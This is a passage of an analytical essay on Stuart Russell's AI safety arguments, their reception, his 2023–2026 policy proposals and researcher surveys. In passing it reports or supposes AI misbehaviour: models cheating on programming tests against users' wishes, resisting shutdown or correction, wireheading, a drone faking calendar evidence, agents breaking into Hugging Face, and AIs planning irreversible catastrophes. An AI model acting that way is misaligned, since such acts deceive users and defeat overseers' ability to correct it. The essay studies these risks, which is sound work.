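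A reader who finds nanotechnology far-fetched may reject the whole argument because of it. But Russell's coffee robot can mislead people too, because it makes the danger seem as minor as fetching coffee. The example is now widely used, and *AGI Ruin* uses a version of Russell's line that you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead to summarize why machines resist correction.

Russell and Yudkowsky treated present harms differently partly because they disagreed about what those harms show. Russell began with social media because he thought it was already a case of the problem. Yudkowsky denied that much could be learned from such cases. He wrote that companies have good commercial reasons to stop their robotic cars from running people over, but that those reasons don't make them solve the harder problems of a system cleverer than its makers, which don't show up in the same way in cars. He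 was probably too dismissive, since language models far less capable than their makers already cheat on programming tests, knowingly doing what their users don't want. He could still be right that a fix for those models would fail in stronger ones.

According to Shah's summary of a podcast interview about the book, Russell wanted to explain AI to the public, persuade AI researchers to change their working model, and recruit scholars from other fields to study how behaviour reveals preferences. *AGI Ruin* could hardly have recruited established researchers, since Yudkowsky wrote in it that the field of AI safety was making no real progress and could not have recognised any. In his *Time* article, which was for everybody, Yudkowsky wrote about a child called Nina who might not live and said bluntly that stopping AI might require accepting some risk of nuclear war. The two men used different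 examples and wanted governments to do different things.

### Earlier ideas about machines that learn what people want

Russell was not the first to propose that a machine should work out what people want instead of following a fixed instruction. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, considered what a superintelligence ought to do if people could build one with stable goals. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, giving him box A follows his instruction without helping him. He would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

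Yudkowsky extended this from one man and one fact to the whole human race. He proposed that the machine should do what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up together for longer. It should act only where these imagined wishes agree. He also named the ways the prediction could fail. *Spread* is unpredictability, *muddle* is self-contradiction, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the people it came from.

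Yudkowsky wanted these doubts to restrict what the machine did more than what it prevented. For example, if it found an 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow, it shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have. Twelve years before the off-switch game, Yudkowsky also wrote that if the young AI's predictions became too chaotic, it would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way instead of guessing.

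He later became much less hopeful about the plan. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends it only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on complicated targets. In *AGI Ruin*, he described it as far beyond what a first attempt could achieve.

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), a paper for a conference on artificial general intelligence, was closer to Russell's proposal. Dewey argued that a reinforcement learner only maximises its reward, which is not what people want from it. He suggested giving the agent many possible utility functions, each with a probability that it revises as it learns. LessWrong's *Value learning* credits him with proposing the approach under that name. The agent scores an action *a* by adding up, over every possible future history *h*,

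Σ P(*h* | *a*) × Σ P(*U* | *h*) *U*(*h*).

The outer sum runs over histories and the inner one over utility functions. P(*h* | *a*) is the probability that the action leads to that history. P(*U* | *h*) is the probability the agent would then give to *U* being the right utility function, and *U*(*h*) is the score *U* gives to the history.

*Value learners & wireheading*, a LessWrong post, illustrates this with a drone delivering a sandwich to either your home or your workplace. Suppose the drone thinks you are equally likely to want the sandwich at either place, and that delivering it to the right place is worth 1 and to the wrong place 0. Flying straight to either is worth 0.5. Checking your calendar first is worth nearly 1, so the drone has a reason to find out what you want. But it might do just as well by changing your calendar to say "home" and then flying there. Whether the changed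 calendar counts as evidence of what you want depends on P(*U* | *h*), the rule for treating events as evidence, which the designers have to supply.

Russell named inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, before either proposal, so neither side simply borrowed the idea from the other. He and his colleagues added a second player to the earlier plans. Dewey's formula treats people as part of the world the agent observes, whereas an assistance game treats the human as a partner who can choose to teach the machine. This allowed Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues to calculate when a machine gains by letting somebody switch it off. Yudkowsky's 2004 AI calls a programmer because its designers decided it should, and he did not show that it would have a reason to keep doing so. The Berkeley calculation does provide a reason, but only under the assumptions that MIRI criticized.

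Their version also came with algorithms that students could run on small problems and publish, which gave ordinary computer scientists a way into the subject. Russell combined that version with his criticism of the standard model.

Russell's goal was also more modest than Yudkowsky's. His machine serves the preferences people already have, as far as their behaviour reveals them, rather than those they might have if they became wiser, as Yudkowsky had proposed. That is easier to test, but the machine will also have to deal with people's ignorance and spite, which Yudkowsky's idealised humanity was meant to have outgrown.

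Yudkowsky warned in 2022 against blurring two approaches to building AI, both of which he thought unworkable, for different reasons. The first is to build an AI that wants exactly what people want and so needs no supervision. The second is to build one that doesn't want exactly what people want but still accepts correction. Russell's machine moves from the second kind to the first as it learns. Russell saw this as the strength of the design, because the machine would accept correction for as long as it had something to learn. Yudkowsky thought it would stop accepting correction at some point, whether or not it had learned the right thing.

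### How the rationalists received the book

Alexander thought *Human Compatible* was important partly because its existence proved that top scientists now considered the subject worth a book. *Superintelligence* had served the same purpose since 2014, but a philosopher had written it, and Alexander called it "unabashedly a weird book". *Bayesian Investor*, another blog, also remarked in January 2020 that Russell had much more of the relevant prestige than any earlier author on the subject.

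Alexander was most impressed by how normal Russell made everything sound. He imagined his mother reading the book and nodding along without alarm. Russell does include strange material, and quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec on a cyberspace full of superminds whose affairs are as far beyond ours as ours are beyond those of bacteria. But he starts from Facebook and self-driving cars, and discusses the far future only when he has to. Alexander first took this for an extraordinary talent, then wondered whether the subject just looks this way to someone who comes to it through cautious researchers rather than, as he had, through transhumanists who liked extreme scenarios.

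Alexander also welcomed the remedy, particularly its answer to *wireheading*, in which a machine seizes control of its reward signal instead of doing its job. A strong enough robot that is rewarded whenever its owner says "thank you" could point a gun at her and make her say it a million times. Russell's robot treats the words as evidence that it has done what she wanted, so it gains nothing by forcing her to say them. But Alexander saw a problem with the robot's starting assumptions. A robot can't learn that someone values paperclips at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays if it never considered that possibility. If it considers every possibility, it may learn only what that person wanted at 12:08 on one particular morning.

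Alexander was not an impartial judge, since the book cites his blog and Russell ends the chapter on the debate with a quotation from it. In the quoted passage, he writes that sceptics say a couple of bright people should start on the problem but nobody should panic or try to ban AI research, while believers say the same two things in the opposite order. Alexander joked that he couldn't have put it better himself. The passage also shows how little many believers were asking for at the time.

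Alexander's one serious reservation was that Russell's chapter on present misuse raised several alarms on poor evidence. In his view, faked videos had done little harm so far, studies did not clearly show that algorithms radicalised people, and automation did not seem to be destroying jobs. He wrote that only a careful reader would notice that Russell knew this. He worried that people might one day dismiss warnings about superintelligence because the same scientists had been wrong about deepfakes. Zack Davis, a LessWrong writer, added in the comments that reputation was not the only problem. He argued that if writers report the arguments that actually convinced them, readers can weigh those against everything else they know and decide for themselves.

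Alexander was too relaxed about deepfakes. In 2024 criminals used a faked video call to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong into transferring about $25 million. But he was right that Russell's claim about social media went beyond the evidence, and Russell repeated it on the radio two years later. Alexander admitted it was odd for someone on his side of the debate to accuse a respectable professor of exaggerating.

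The more technical reviewers were close to Russell. Alex Turner, who had spent two summers at CHAI, began *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"* by wondering how Russell had argued the case well enough to win praise from two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Turner later added a warning to the review, saying he had treated a reward function as specifying a system's goal, which he now considered a serious misconception about how training works. The same criticism applies to much of the discussion on both sides about fixed objectives in those years.

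Shah agreed with the central proposal, that a machine should be useful for our objectives and not just good at achieving its own. He mainly complained that the book makes safety sound like a matter of optimising the right thing. Other students at CHAI were working on how to keep systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions and how to see what those systems were doing, and Shah expected those problems to remain. He also thought it extremely hard to build a fully correct model of how human behaviour follows from human preferences. People might fix mistakes as they appeared, because an uncertain machine would let them, but he wasn't sure this would be enough.

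Shah found the chapters on how AI should deal with more than one human the least developed. Russell had noted that a machine that serves only its owner may treat everyone else badly. If Harriet is going to be late for a meeting with Ivan, her machine might arrange for Ivan to be even later. A machine that gave everybody's interests equal weight would leave Harriet to help people in Somalia, so nobody would buy one. Russell thought laws would not solve this, because a clever machine would find the loopholes. Shah replied that people already punish each other for behaviour that is legal but antisocial, and that they might still manage to do so if everybody had such a machine. He said this would depend on whether AI helped people more with breaking norms or with catching those who broke them.

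### Russell's change of tone by 2026

In his book and lectures, Russell rarely dwelt on how people might die, and his examples were mostly accidents. He could still sound alarmed in public, and in 2021 he told the BBC that the world was at a point of extreme danger.

In September 2026 Russell told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that AI systems could start a nuclear war by making Americans and Chinese hate each other and by faking signs of a missile launch. He said they could also teach a sect like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that, in his account, believed it had a duty to kill everyone, to make a deadly pathogen. He described the humanoid robots that Elon Musk promises as limbs of a single AI running in data centres. In November he told NDTV that machines might turn off the sun for a few days, freezing the Earth into a ball of nitrogen and oxygen and killing everyone in about 72 hours.

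The figures for the frozen Earth are wrong. The planet gives off about 240 watts of heat per square metre, enough to cool the atmosphere by roughly two degrees a day if the sun went out, and heat from the oceans would slow the cooling. Nitrogen freezes only at about −210 °C. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology is at least meant to rest on worked-out physics. An interviewer had asked Russell what loss of control would look like, and he probably meant only that a superior intelligence could do things we have not thought of, but few of his examples in 2019 were so easy to dismiss.

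Russell had used animals before to explain the danger in terms of power. In *Human Compatible*, he asked whether people would become like gorillas, whose survival depends on our moods, and he used chimpanzees to answer Kevin Kelly. In September 2026, he used chimpanzees to illustrate ignorance. He said that they could not explain how humans might wipe them out, because they have no idea what a nuclear weapon is, and that we may not understand the risk from superintelligence until it is too late. *AGI Ruin* contains the same argument with an air conditioner as the example. People in the thirteenth century could study its design and still not see why the air comes out cold, because they would not know the physics it relies on.

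The oxygen example changed in a similar way. In Russell's 2019 version, people suffocated as a side effect of a machine's plan to save the oceans. In November 2026 he suggested that machines that saw humans as a threat might remove the oxygen to get rid of them, and would probably be glad not to rust. Both the accident and the attack can follow from his theory, since a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to remove anyone who might interfere. But the new version sounds much more like the hostile robots he used to tell audiences to forget.

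Some of what Russell said in 2026 reflects a change of belief. In 2020 he was reasonably confident only that superintelligence would arrive by the end of the century. Asked in September 2026 whether AI could threaten human existence within years, he said it definitely could if people made mistakes in developing and governing it. He had also thought deep learning would hit a wall, but by November he was saying that AI systems were better mathematicians than all the maths professors. The systems' progress in between gave him good reason to revise both views.

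He also became less confident that people would get a warning before a catastrophe. In 2020 he told Pinker that they would probably get some warnings. In a September 2026 interview he argued that AI systems have no incentive to cause a disaster from which people could recover, because governments would then shut down the industry and the systems with it. Any catastrophe the systems planned would therefore be irreversible. This is very close to Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try. Russell's argument applies only to systems that can plan that far ahead. In the same interview, he pointed to the break-in at Hugging Face as a loss of control that had already happened, which is the kind of warning he had predicted in 2020.

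Russell's remark in November that AI systems have "a very strong self-preservation instinct" is harder to defend. He said that people know this from observation and, to some extent, measurement, but the shutdown tests of 2025 don't show whether the models valued their own existence or were only finishing a task. He could still make the better argument he made to LeCun in 2019, that the danger requires no such instinct.

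He also repeated points from *Human Compatible*. He asked NDTV's viewers how people can keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves, which is how he defined the problem of control in 2019. He again described a slow route in which people hand one job after another to machines and lose the ability to take the work back. He attributed the estimates he mentioned, of a 10 to 50 percent chance of extinction, to the heads of AI companies and did not offer one of his own.

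Russell has not adopted Yudkowsky's view that nobody can solve the problem in time. He told NDTV in September that countries had agreed to ban the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, which has largely recovered, and that companies can't sell an aeroplane until it meets safety requirements. He wanted AI companies to face the same condition, and he spoke as if some might one day meet it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect any company to meet it with methods like today's.

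## What Russell asked governments to do

The aeroplane standard that Russell now wants for AI is far stricter than anything he first asked for. In 2014 he thought regulation of basic research infeasible and misdirected. In *Human Compatible*, published in 2019, he discussed governance in only a few pages near the end. He wrote there that a law requiring AI systems to be safe and controllable would have no force, because nobody had defined those words precisely or knew how to build a system that satisfied them. In his review, *Russell’s Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson took Russell to be asking only for a few people to look into the problem, with perhaps eighty years to do it.

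### Two letters in 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Russell began asking for much more. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory did so. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable, though it named nobody to verify it, and that governments should impose one if the laboratories refused.

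In May he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it. The statement contained no specific demands, so they could sign it without changing anything at their companies.

### The Senate testimony

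Russell made specific proposals to a subcommittee of the US Senate on 25 July 2023, when he testified with Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, repeated the story of King Midas and raised a problem his book had not covered. Language models learn to imitate what people write, and people write to persuade, to sell or to win somebody's affection. He told the senators that the models may pick up such goals, and that "we have no way to find out what they are". Regulators can't approve an objective that nobody can identify, so most of his proposals concern what a system does and who is responsible for it.

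| What he asked for | Who would have to comply | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|
| Licences and registration | Companies that provide AI, which would register their hardware, their software and possibly their large training runs | A regulator would keep the register |
| An absolute right to know whether one is dealing with a machine | Anyone who puts a machine in touch with the public | Common standards for labelling what machines produce |
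| Access to systems and data | Companies whose systems deal with large numbers of people | Outside researchers would measure the effects |
| An off switch | Providers, for the system and every copy of it | The provider would have to demonstrate that the switch works |
| Removal from the market | Providers of systems that cross set limits | Incident reports, then evidence from the provider that the behaviour will not recur |
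| No algorithm that can decide to kill | Makers of armed devices, including civilian ones | In the simplest version, no computer may control a device designed to injure people |
| Hardware that runs only safe software | Makers of chips and computers | The machine would check each program before running it |

Russell tried to make licensing sound less heavy-handed by comparing it to restaurant permits. A restaurant needs about ten permits, he said, yet Americans open some 50,000 restaurants a year. He added that food safety experts had told him sandwiches face far more regulations than AI. The comparison shows that permits don't have to stop an industry from growing. But it gives little idea of what an AI licence would involve, because inspectors know what a safe kitchen looks like, whereas safe AI is less well understood.

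The right to know is hard to enforce for text, since nobody can reliably tell who or what wrote a short passage. At the hearing, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Russell recommended an idea from the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group he advised. Companies would keep every output of their models in an encrypted store, and a social media platform could check a passage against the store without seeing anyone's private conversations. The system would miss text from companies that didn't take part and from people running downloaded models at home.

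Russell wanted access to data partly because he had failed to get it. His group had negotiated with a large platform for three years before it backed out, and an official at the OECD told him he was about the tenth person with the same story. Such access could settle whether social media algorithms learn to change their users, a claim he had been making since 2019 on thin evidence.

The law proposed in Russell's testimony would require providers to build an off switch and use it if, for example, the system copied itself or broke into other computers. The provider would then have to withdraw the system until the provider could show that this would never happen again. This switch doesn't depend on the machine's reasoning, unlike the one in the off-switch game.

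Russell valued this penalty mainly as an incentive. He estimated that investors were putting $10 billion a month into companies pursuing general-purpose AI, about ten times what the National Science Foundation was spending on all of science. No public agency could therefore match the companies on safety research, but a company that might lose its product overnight would have good reason to spend its own money finding out how the product works. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing and had been a state attorney general, said that consumers often ignore recalls. Ignored recalls matter less for a chatbot, which a company can turn off on its own servers, than for a model that people have already downloaded.

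Russell's hardware proposal was meant to stop people who ignore the law. He thought it practically impossible to police the spread of software, but only a handful of companies can make advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. Today's computers run almost any program that hasn't been identified as malicious, and he wanted to replace them with computers that run only programs known to be safe. At first, the hardware might only check for an authorised producer's digital signature. Later, each program would carry a mathematical proof of its safety, which the hardware could check quickly.

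Computer scientists invented such *proof-carrying code* in the 1990s. It works because a proof can be easy to check even when it is very hard to find, like the solution to a sudoku. They have used it to prove narrow properties, such as that a program never touches another program's memory. Nobody knows how to state "will not help anyone build a weapon" in a form that a chip could check. Russell admitted that the whole change would be "a huge lift".

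A new federal agency would run most of this and write its own rules, because Congress can't pass a new bill every time the technology changes. The European Union, for example, had to add a section on language models to its AI Act while still drafting it. Russell also wanted an international body, perhaps modelled on those for nuclear energy, aviation or shipping. When the senators asked the witnesses for their one or two most important recommendations, he chose creating the agency and removing offending systems from the market.

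### Red lines and the burden of proof

Russell conceded in his testimony that nobody could write a safety criterion that would exclude exactly those systems that might cause extinction. He had raised this difficulty in 2019, and he now had a way around it. According to China Daily, he told reporters in January 2025 that general-purpose AI can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to define "safe", but that people can list some things they definitely don't want a system to do. He calls these limits *behavioural red lines*.

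In December 2023, Russell gave a Senate forum a short list of requirements for AI systems (Russell, 2023, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*). Before releasing a system, its developer would have to prove that it will not copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information relevant to national security or defame real people. Every copy of an open-source model would have to register itself and contain code that let a regulator shut it down. But Russell warned in the same statement that people can very easily strip the safety training out of open-source models. They could presumably remove the shutdown code too, so this requirement would probably work only on special hardware.

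He gave a fuller account with eight colleagues in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). They distinguished rules about how people use AI from rules about how AI behaves. A limit on police use of video surveillance restricts people, and the law can usually deal with offenders afterwards. A behavioural red line applies to the machine, even when it is carrying out a reasonable request. For example, an AI agent must not spy on someone through a webcam, even if that would help its user.

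Russell and his colleagues wanted each red line to be clear enough to measure, to forbid something obviously unacceptable, and to apply everywhere. They also wanted compliance to be difficult, so that developers would have to learn how their systems work rather than just filter a few words out of the answers.

They listed nine candidates and admitted that several fail their own tests. Whether advice helps somebody build a biological weapon depends on what that person already knows, and countries define defamation and discrimination differently. This is awkward for Russell, who had used defamation as a leading example in both of his 2023 statements. A system copying itself or breaking into computers is a better candidate, because investigators can usually establish whether it happened.

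The forum article was also more flexible about evidence. It called formal proof the gold standard but allowed other methods, including a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. Engineers already write safety cases for military equipment. After release, monitoring software would watch for violations and could shut the system down automatically.

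Who bears the burden of proof matters so much because today's systems are opaque. If a regulator had to show that a new model would break into other computers, the regulator would usually fail and the model would go on sale, because nobody can tell this by inspecting the model. If the developer has to show that it won't, the model stays off the market for the same reason. Russell accepted this consequence, telling the senators "so be it" if a provider can't show that its system meets the criteria.

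He repeated the point in September 2025, when he backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations supported the call for an international agreement, according to Tech Life's *Red lines for AI* (2025). At a press briefing covered in *Ai global red lines extreme risk united nations*, Russell said that companies "can comply by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the more common name for what he calls general-purpose AI. The campaign had not yet decided what the lines should be. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a later meeting at which 76 experts from 16 countries tried to identify unacceptable risks.

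The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 crossed a line that Russell had named three years earlier. But OpenAI was testing those agents, not selling their services, so removal from the market would be an ill-suited penalty. Russell's position has since broadened. In September he told NDTV that countries need guarantees that a system people could lose control of "cannot be built, let alone deployed".

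### Reactors and the arithmetic of New Delhi

Russell compares AI with nuclear power more often than with anything else. He told the Senate that reactor designers once had to show that their reactors would have no more than one major core accident in 10,000 years, then in a million, and now in 10 million. They could meet the tougher standards because they came to understand their materials and designs much better.

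On the sidelines of an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell put numbers on the comparison between AI and nuclear power. Mint (2026) reported him as saying that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million a year. He said that some AI companies put the risk of extinction from their technology at 10 to 20 percent, and that engineers at those companies had told him 60 or 70 percent. He concluded that "we're off by a factor of 10 to 50 million."

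These figures don't give that result. Ten percent divided by one in 10 million is 1 million (0.1 ÷ 0.0000001), and 70 percent gives 7 million. A factor of 10 million would mean extinction was certain, and 50 million would require a probability of 500 percent. Russell may have misspoken, or Mint may have left out a step. A factor of 1 million would support his argument just as well, but the error is a bad one to make when criticising other people's engineering.

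The calculation also compares risks over different periods. Russell's nuclear limit is for one year, while company leaders usually give the risk for the whole venture, without a deadline. Spread evenly over 20 years, a 20 percent risk comes to about 1.1 percent a year, which is 110,000 times the limit. Russell's limit is also stricter than the target that advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency have set for new plants, which is one severe core accident in 100,000 years of operation. A 10 percent risk is 10,000 times that target.

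It is harder to say whether the two kinds of number can be compared at all. Engineers can't watch reactors for 10 million years, so they calculate the reactor figure from the observed failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, using a model of how such failures combine. These models can leave things out. The world's power reactors have run for a total of about 20,000 reactor-years and have had at least five core meltdowns, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, although all five reactors were older designs.

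Still, other engineers can check such a calculation line by line. They can't do that with a chief executive's estimate of 20 percent, because it sums up one person's judgment. Somebody equally well informed can say 1 percent, and neither can show that the other is wrong. The engineers who gave Russell the highest figures had also chosen to talk to him. Sarah Erfani, a University of Melbourne professor on the same panel, told Mint that she did not expect "doom and gloom" within five years.

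Dividing the personal estimate by the calculated one therefore doesn't give a real measurement, though it looks like one. Russell's argument doesn't depend on this ratio. Regulators would not license a reactor if the company said the reactor had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, or if it said it had no way to calculate the risk. AI companies are in one of these two positions, whichever estimate is right.

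### From slowing down to a barrier

In October 2025 Russell signed another Future of Life Institute statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. He described this as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. Unlike the pause proposed in 2023, the prohibition had no end date, and the statement didn't specify who would decide whether its conditions had been met.

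By then he was also leading the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a volunteer body that refuses corporate gifts. It has discussed a binding rule for its members, like the American Medical Association's rule against doctors taking part in executions. If enough researchers joined, such a rule could restrain them even where governments do nothing.

The association held a conference with UNESCO in Paris in February 2026. According to The Straits Times' *AI triggering ‘flashing warning signals’, researcher says*, Russell asked the audience there to imagine that the world had set up safety tests for advanced AI and that systems had begun to fail them. He meant that this was already happening. He placed some hope in "middle powers" outside the United States and China, citing the EU's rules, and told the audience it was their job to mobilise voters.

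In May Russell testified for Elon Musk in a federal court in Oakland, California. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, was suing it for allegedly breaking its promise to remain a nonprofit. Russell was his only expert witness on the technology, and Musk's lawyers paid him $5,000 an hour, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). Russell told the court that the "winner-take-all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity. That criticism also applied to Musk, who owns a competing AI company.

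ABC News reported that the judge had told the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) noted that Russell's evidence did not answer the central legal question. His testimony was consistent with what he had said for years without a fee, but anyone who calls him a disinterested scientist now has to mention that he was paid to testify.

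In September 2026 Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should control the pace of its most advanced work. When NDTV asked Russell about it, he said that slowing down was "just not the right way to think about it". He compared it to a driver heading for a cliff at 60 miles an hour who proposes slowing to 40. Russell wanted a barrier that a company could pass only after demonstrating that its system was safe. He thought Amodei was really asking for the same thing, and he was disappointed that Mark Zuckerberg and President Trump disagreed.

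### Would it work?

Small companies and open-source developers have the most obvious reason to object. A safety case for a powerful model could take a large team months, and Google can afford that more easily than a start-up. Andrew Ng, Russell's former collaborator, suggested in 2023 that large companies were encouraging fears of extinction because regulation would protect them from open-source competitors. At the Senate hearing, Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the panel, said the true nightmare was AI in the hands of two or three corporations. Blumenthal added that industries often capture the agencies that regulate them. He proposed letting citizens sue AI companies directly, and all three witnesses nodded.

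Russell was aware of the danger. He wrote that one attraction of software that carries its own proof was that it would need no "cumbersome and potentially restrictive licensing authorities", because a student's proof would count for as much as Microsoft's. This is a good answer, but the technology doesn't exist yet. Until it does, his rules would probably favour companies with large legal and safety departments, although they would also give a regulator the power to take those companies' main products off the market.

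A more basic objection is that no developer can supply the proof. Russell told the Senate that if existing safety methods were reactors, they would "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently". Any chatbot that discusses real people will occasionally say something false and damaging about one of them. A rule that keeps it off the market until its maker can show that this will never happen again would, applied literally, permanently withdraw every large language model now in use.

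Russell told the senators that there is "no real tradeoff between safety and innovation", but for these models there plainly is one, since hundreds of millions of people would lose something they find useful. Aviation regulators certify an aircraft when its calculated risk of a catastrophic failure is extremely low, without requiring proof that it will never crash. A red line that allowed a very small rate of violations would be closer to the examples he often cites. He could reasonably insist that no system ever copy itself across the internet, because one failure might be impossible to reverse, but he couldn't reasonably insist that a system never produce libel.

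A system could also cross none of the red lines and still be dangerous. Russell calls the rules necessary but not sufficient, and hopes that developers will learn how to control their systems by working to comply. They might instead train away each forbidden behaviour separately and learn very little about control.

The third difficulty is competition between countries. Blumenthal did not believe that a pause would happen, and compared the industry to a gold rush. Russell had been in China the month before the hearing. He told senators that its laboratories were mostly building inferior copies of American systems, and that people had slightly overstated the threat from them. That judgment was out of date by January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones.

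Russell's main answer is that every country should want the same minimum standards, as with the gases that damaged the ozone layer, because everyone suffers if any country loses control of a very capable system, regardless of who is ahead. But manufacturers had substitutes for those gases, and no country expected to dominate the others by making more of them. A government that thinks it can keep control of a superintelligence may well decide that being first is worth the risk, so Russell's argument depends on governments already believing him about the danger.

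### What has become law

The EU has gone furthest towards what Russell asked for. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, bans some uses of AI and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can order them to withdraw a model. But these developers don't need a licence, and they carry out much of the assessment themselves.

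In the United States, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed, two months after the hearing, a licensing system with an independent oversight body, but Congress has created neither. Russell publicly supported a California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A milder state law the following year required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

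The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024, in a statement rather than a treaty, that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. No government yet requires chips to check whether software is safe, or requires developers to prove, before releasing a model, that it won't cross a red line.

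## Did Russell make the concern respectable?

The concern gained standing between 2008 and 2023, and Russell's admirers give him much of the credit. Omohundro's early audiences had shouted at him for a very similar warning, whereas governments asked Russell for advice, though they have turned little of what he called for into law.

A concern is *respectable* here if people can raise it in their profession without losing standing, even when most of their colleagues disagree. Nobody can measure respectability directly, but it affects what AI researchers tell pollsters, how journalists treat the subject, who funds research on it and what officials do, all of which leave a record.

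### What researchers thought of his argument

AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times since 2016. In the first three surveys, it showed some respondents part of the text that Russell wrote for Edge.org in 2014. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reproduces the question, which began "Stuart Russell summarizes an argument". The excerpt included both problems he had described and his mathematical point about neglected variables, and ended with King Midas, but did not mention extinction. Respondents then said whether the argument pointed at an important problem, how valuable it was to work on that problem compared with others in AI, and how hard it was by the same comparison.

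Grace, Salvatier and colleagues published the first survey results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) cover the next two waves. The group did not publish the fourth until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report by Portfolio, describes how that wave worked.

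| Wave | Fieldwork | Researchers invited | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 May to 28 June 2016 | 1,634 authors from NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML, two leading conferences | 352 (21%) |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | About 4,271 authors from the same two conferences | 738 (17%) |
| 2023 | 11 to 24 October 2023 | 18,459 authors from those two and four other venues | 2,778 (15%) |
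| 2024 | December 2024 | 19,874 authors from the same six venues | 2,052 (10%), of whom 1,580 counted after screening |

The answers about Russell's argument were as follows.

| Question | Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an important problem? | No, not a real problem | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| | No, not an important problem | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| | Yes, moderately important | 31% | 24% | 32% |
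| | Yes, very important | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| | Yes, among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| How valuable is work on it today? | Much less than other problems | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| | Less | 41% | 30% | 22% |
| | As valuable | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| | More | 7% | 19% | 22% |
| | Much more | 1.4% | 8% | 9% |
| How hard is it? | Much easier than other problems | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| | Easier | 19% | 9% | 10% |
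| | As hard | 42% | 29% | 30% |
| | Harder | 23% | 31% | 36% |
| | Much harder | 10% | 26% | 21% |

In 2016, three years before *Human Compatible*, 70 percent of survey respondents already considered the problem Russell described at least moderately important, though three of the five possible answers began with "yes", which made agreement easy. But on a question about value, which had a balanced scale, 63 percent thought work on this problem less valuable than work on other problems in AI, and only about 8 percent thought it more valuable.

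By 2022 the share who considered it less valuable had fallen 23 points to 40 percent, and the share who called the problem very important or among the most important in the field had risen from 39 to 58 percent. Each person got a random selection of questions, so only part of the sample answered this one. But even with only 100 answers in each year, sampling error would produce a fall that large about once in a thousand times.

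In 2023, 30 percent of the researchers surveyed thought work on Russell's problem was less valuable than other work in AI, 39 percent thought it equally valuable and 31 percent thought it more valuable. If researchers rated every problem in AI on this scale, consistent answers would balance around the middle. So they rated Russell's problem about as worthwhile as others in the field. That is close to what "respectable" means, though it falls well short of what Russell wanted.

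### Before and after ChatGPT

The 2022 wave ran about six months after the Reith Lectures and closed almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so comparing 2016 with 2022 is the best test of whether opinion moved during the years of Russell's book and lectures. The 2023 wave came after ChatGPT, GPT-4, two widely signed letters about AI safety and the first moves by several governments to regulate AI, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* notes (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). That wave also sampled six venues instead of two, although the 2023 respondents from the original two held very similar opinions wherever the researchers checked.

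The share who placed Russell's problem among the most important in the field nevertheless fell from 21 to 13 percent, and the share who placed it in the top two categories fell from 58 to 54 percent. ChatGPT and the public warnings that followed it can't explain the earlier rise, which came before them. They may explain some of the further increase in the number of people who thought the problem worth working on.

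The earlier comparison is complicated too, because language models improved enormously between 2016 and 2022. Also, the day before the 2022 wave opened, the *Washington Post* reported that a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, believed one of the company's chatbots was sentient. Russell's excerpt begins by dismissing "spooky emergent consciousness", so it may have seemed unusually sensible to someone who had just read that story.

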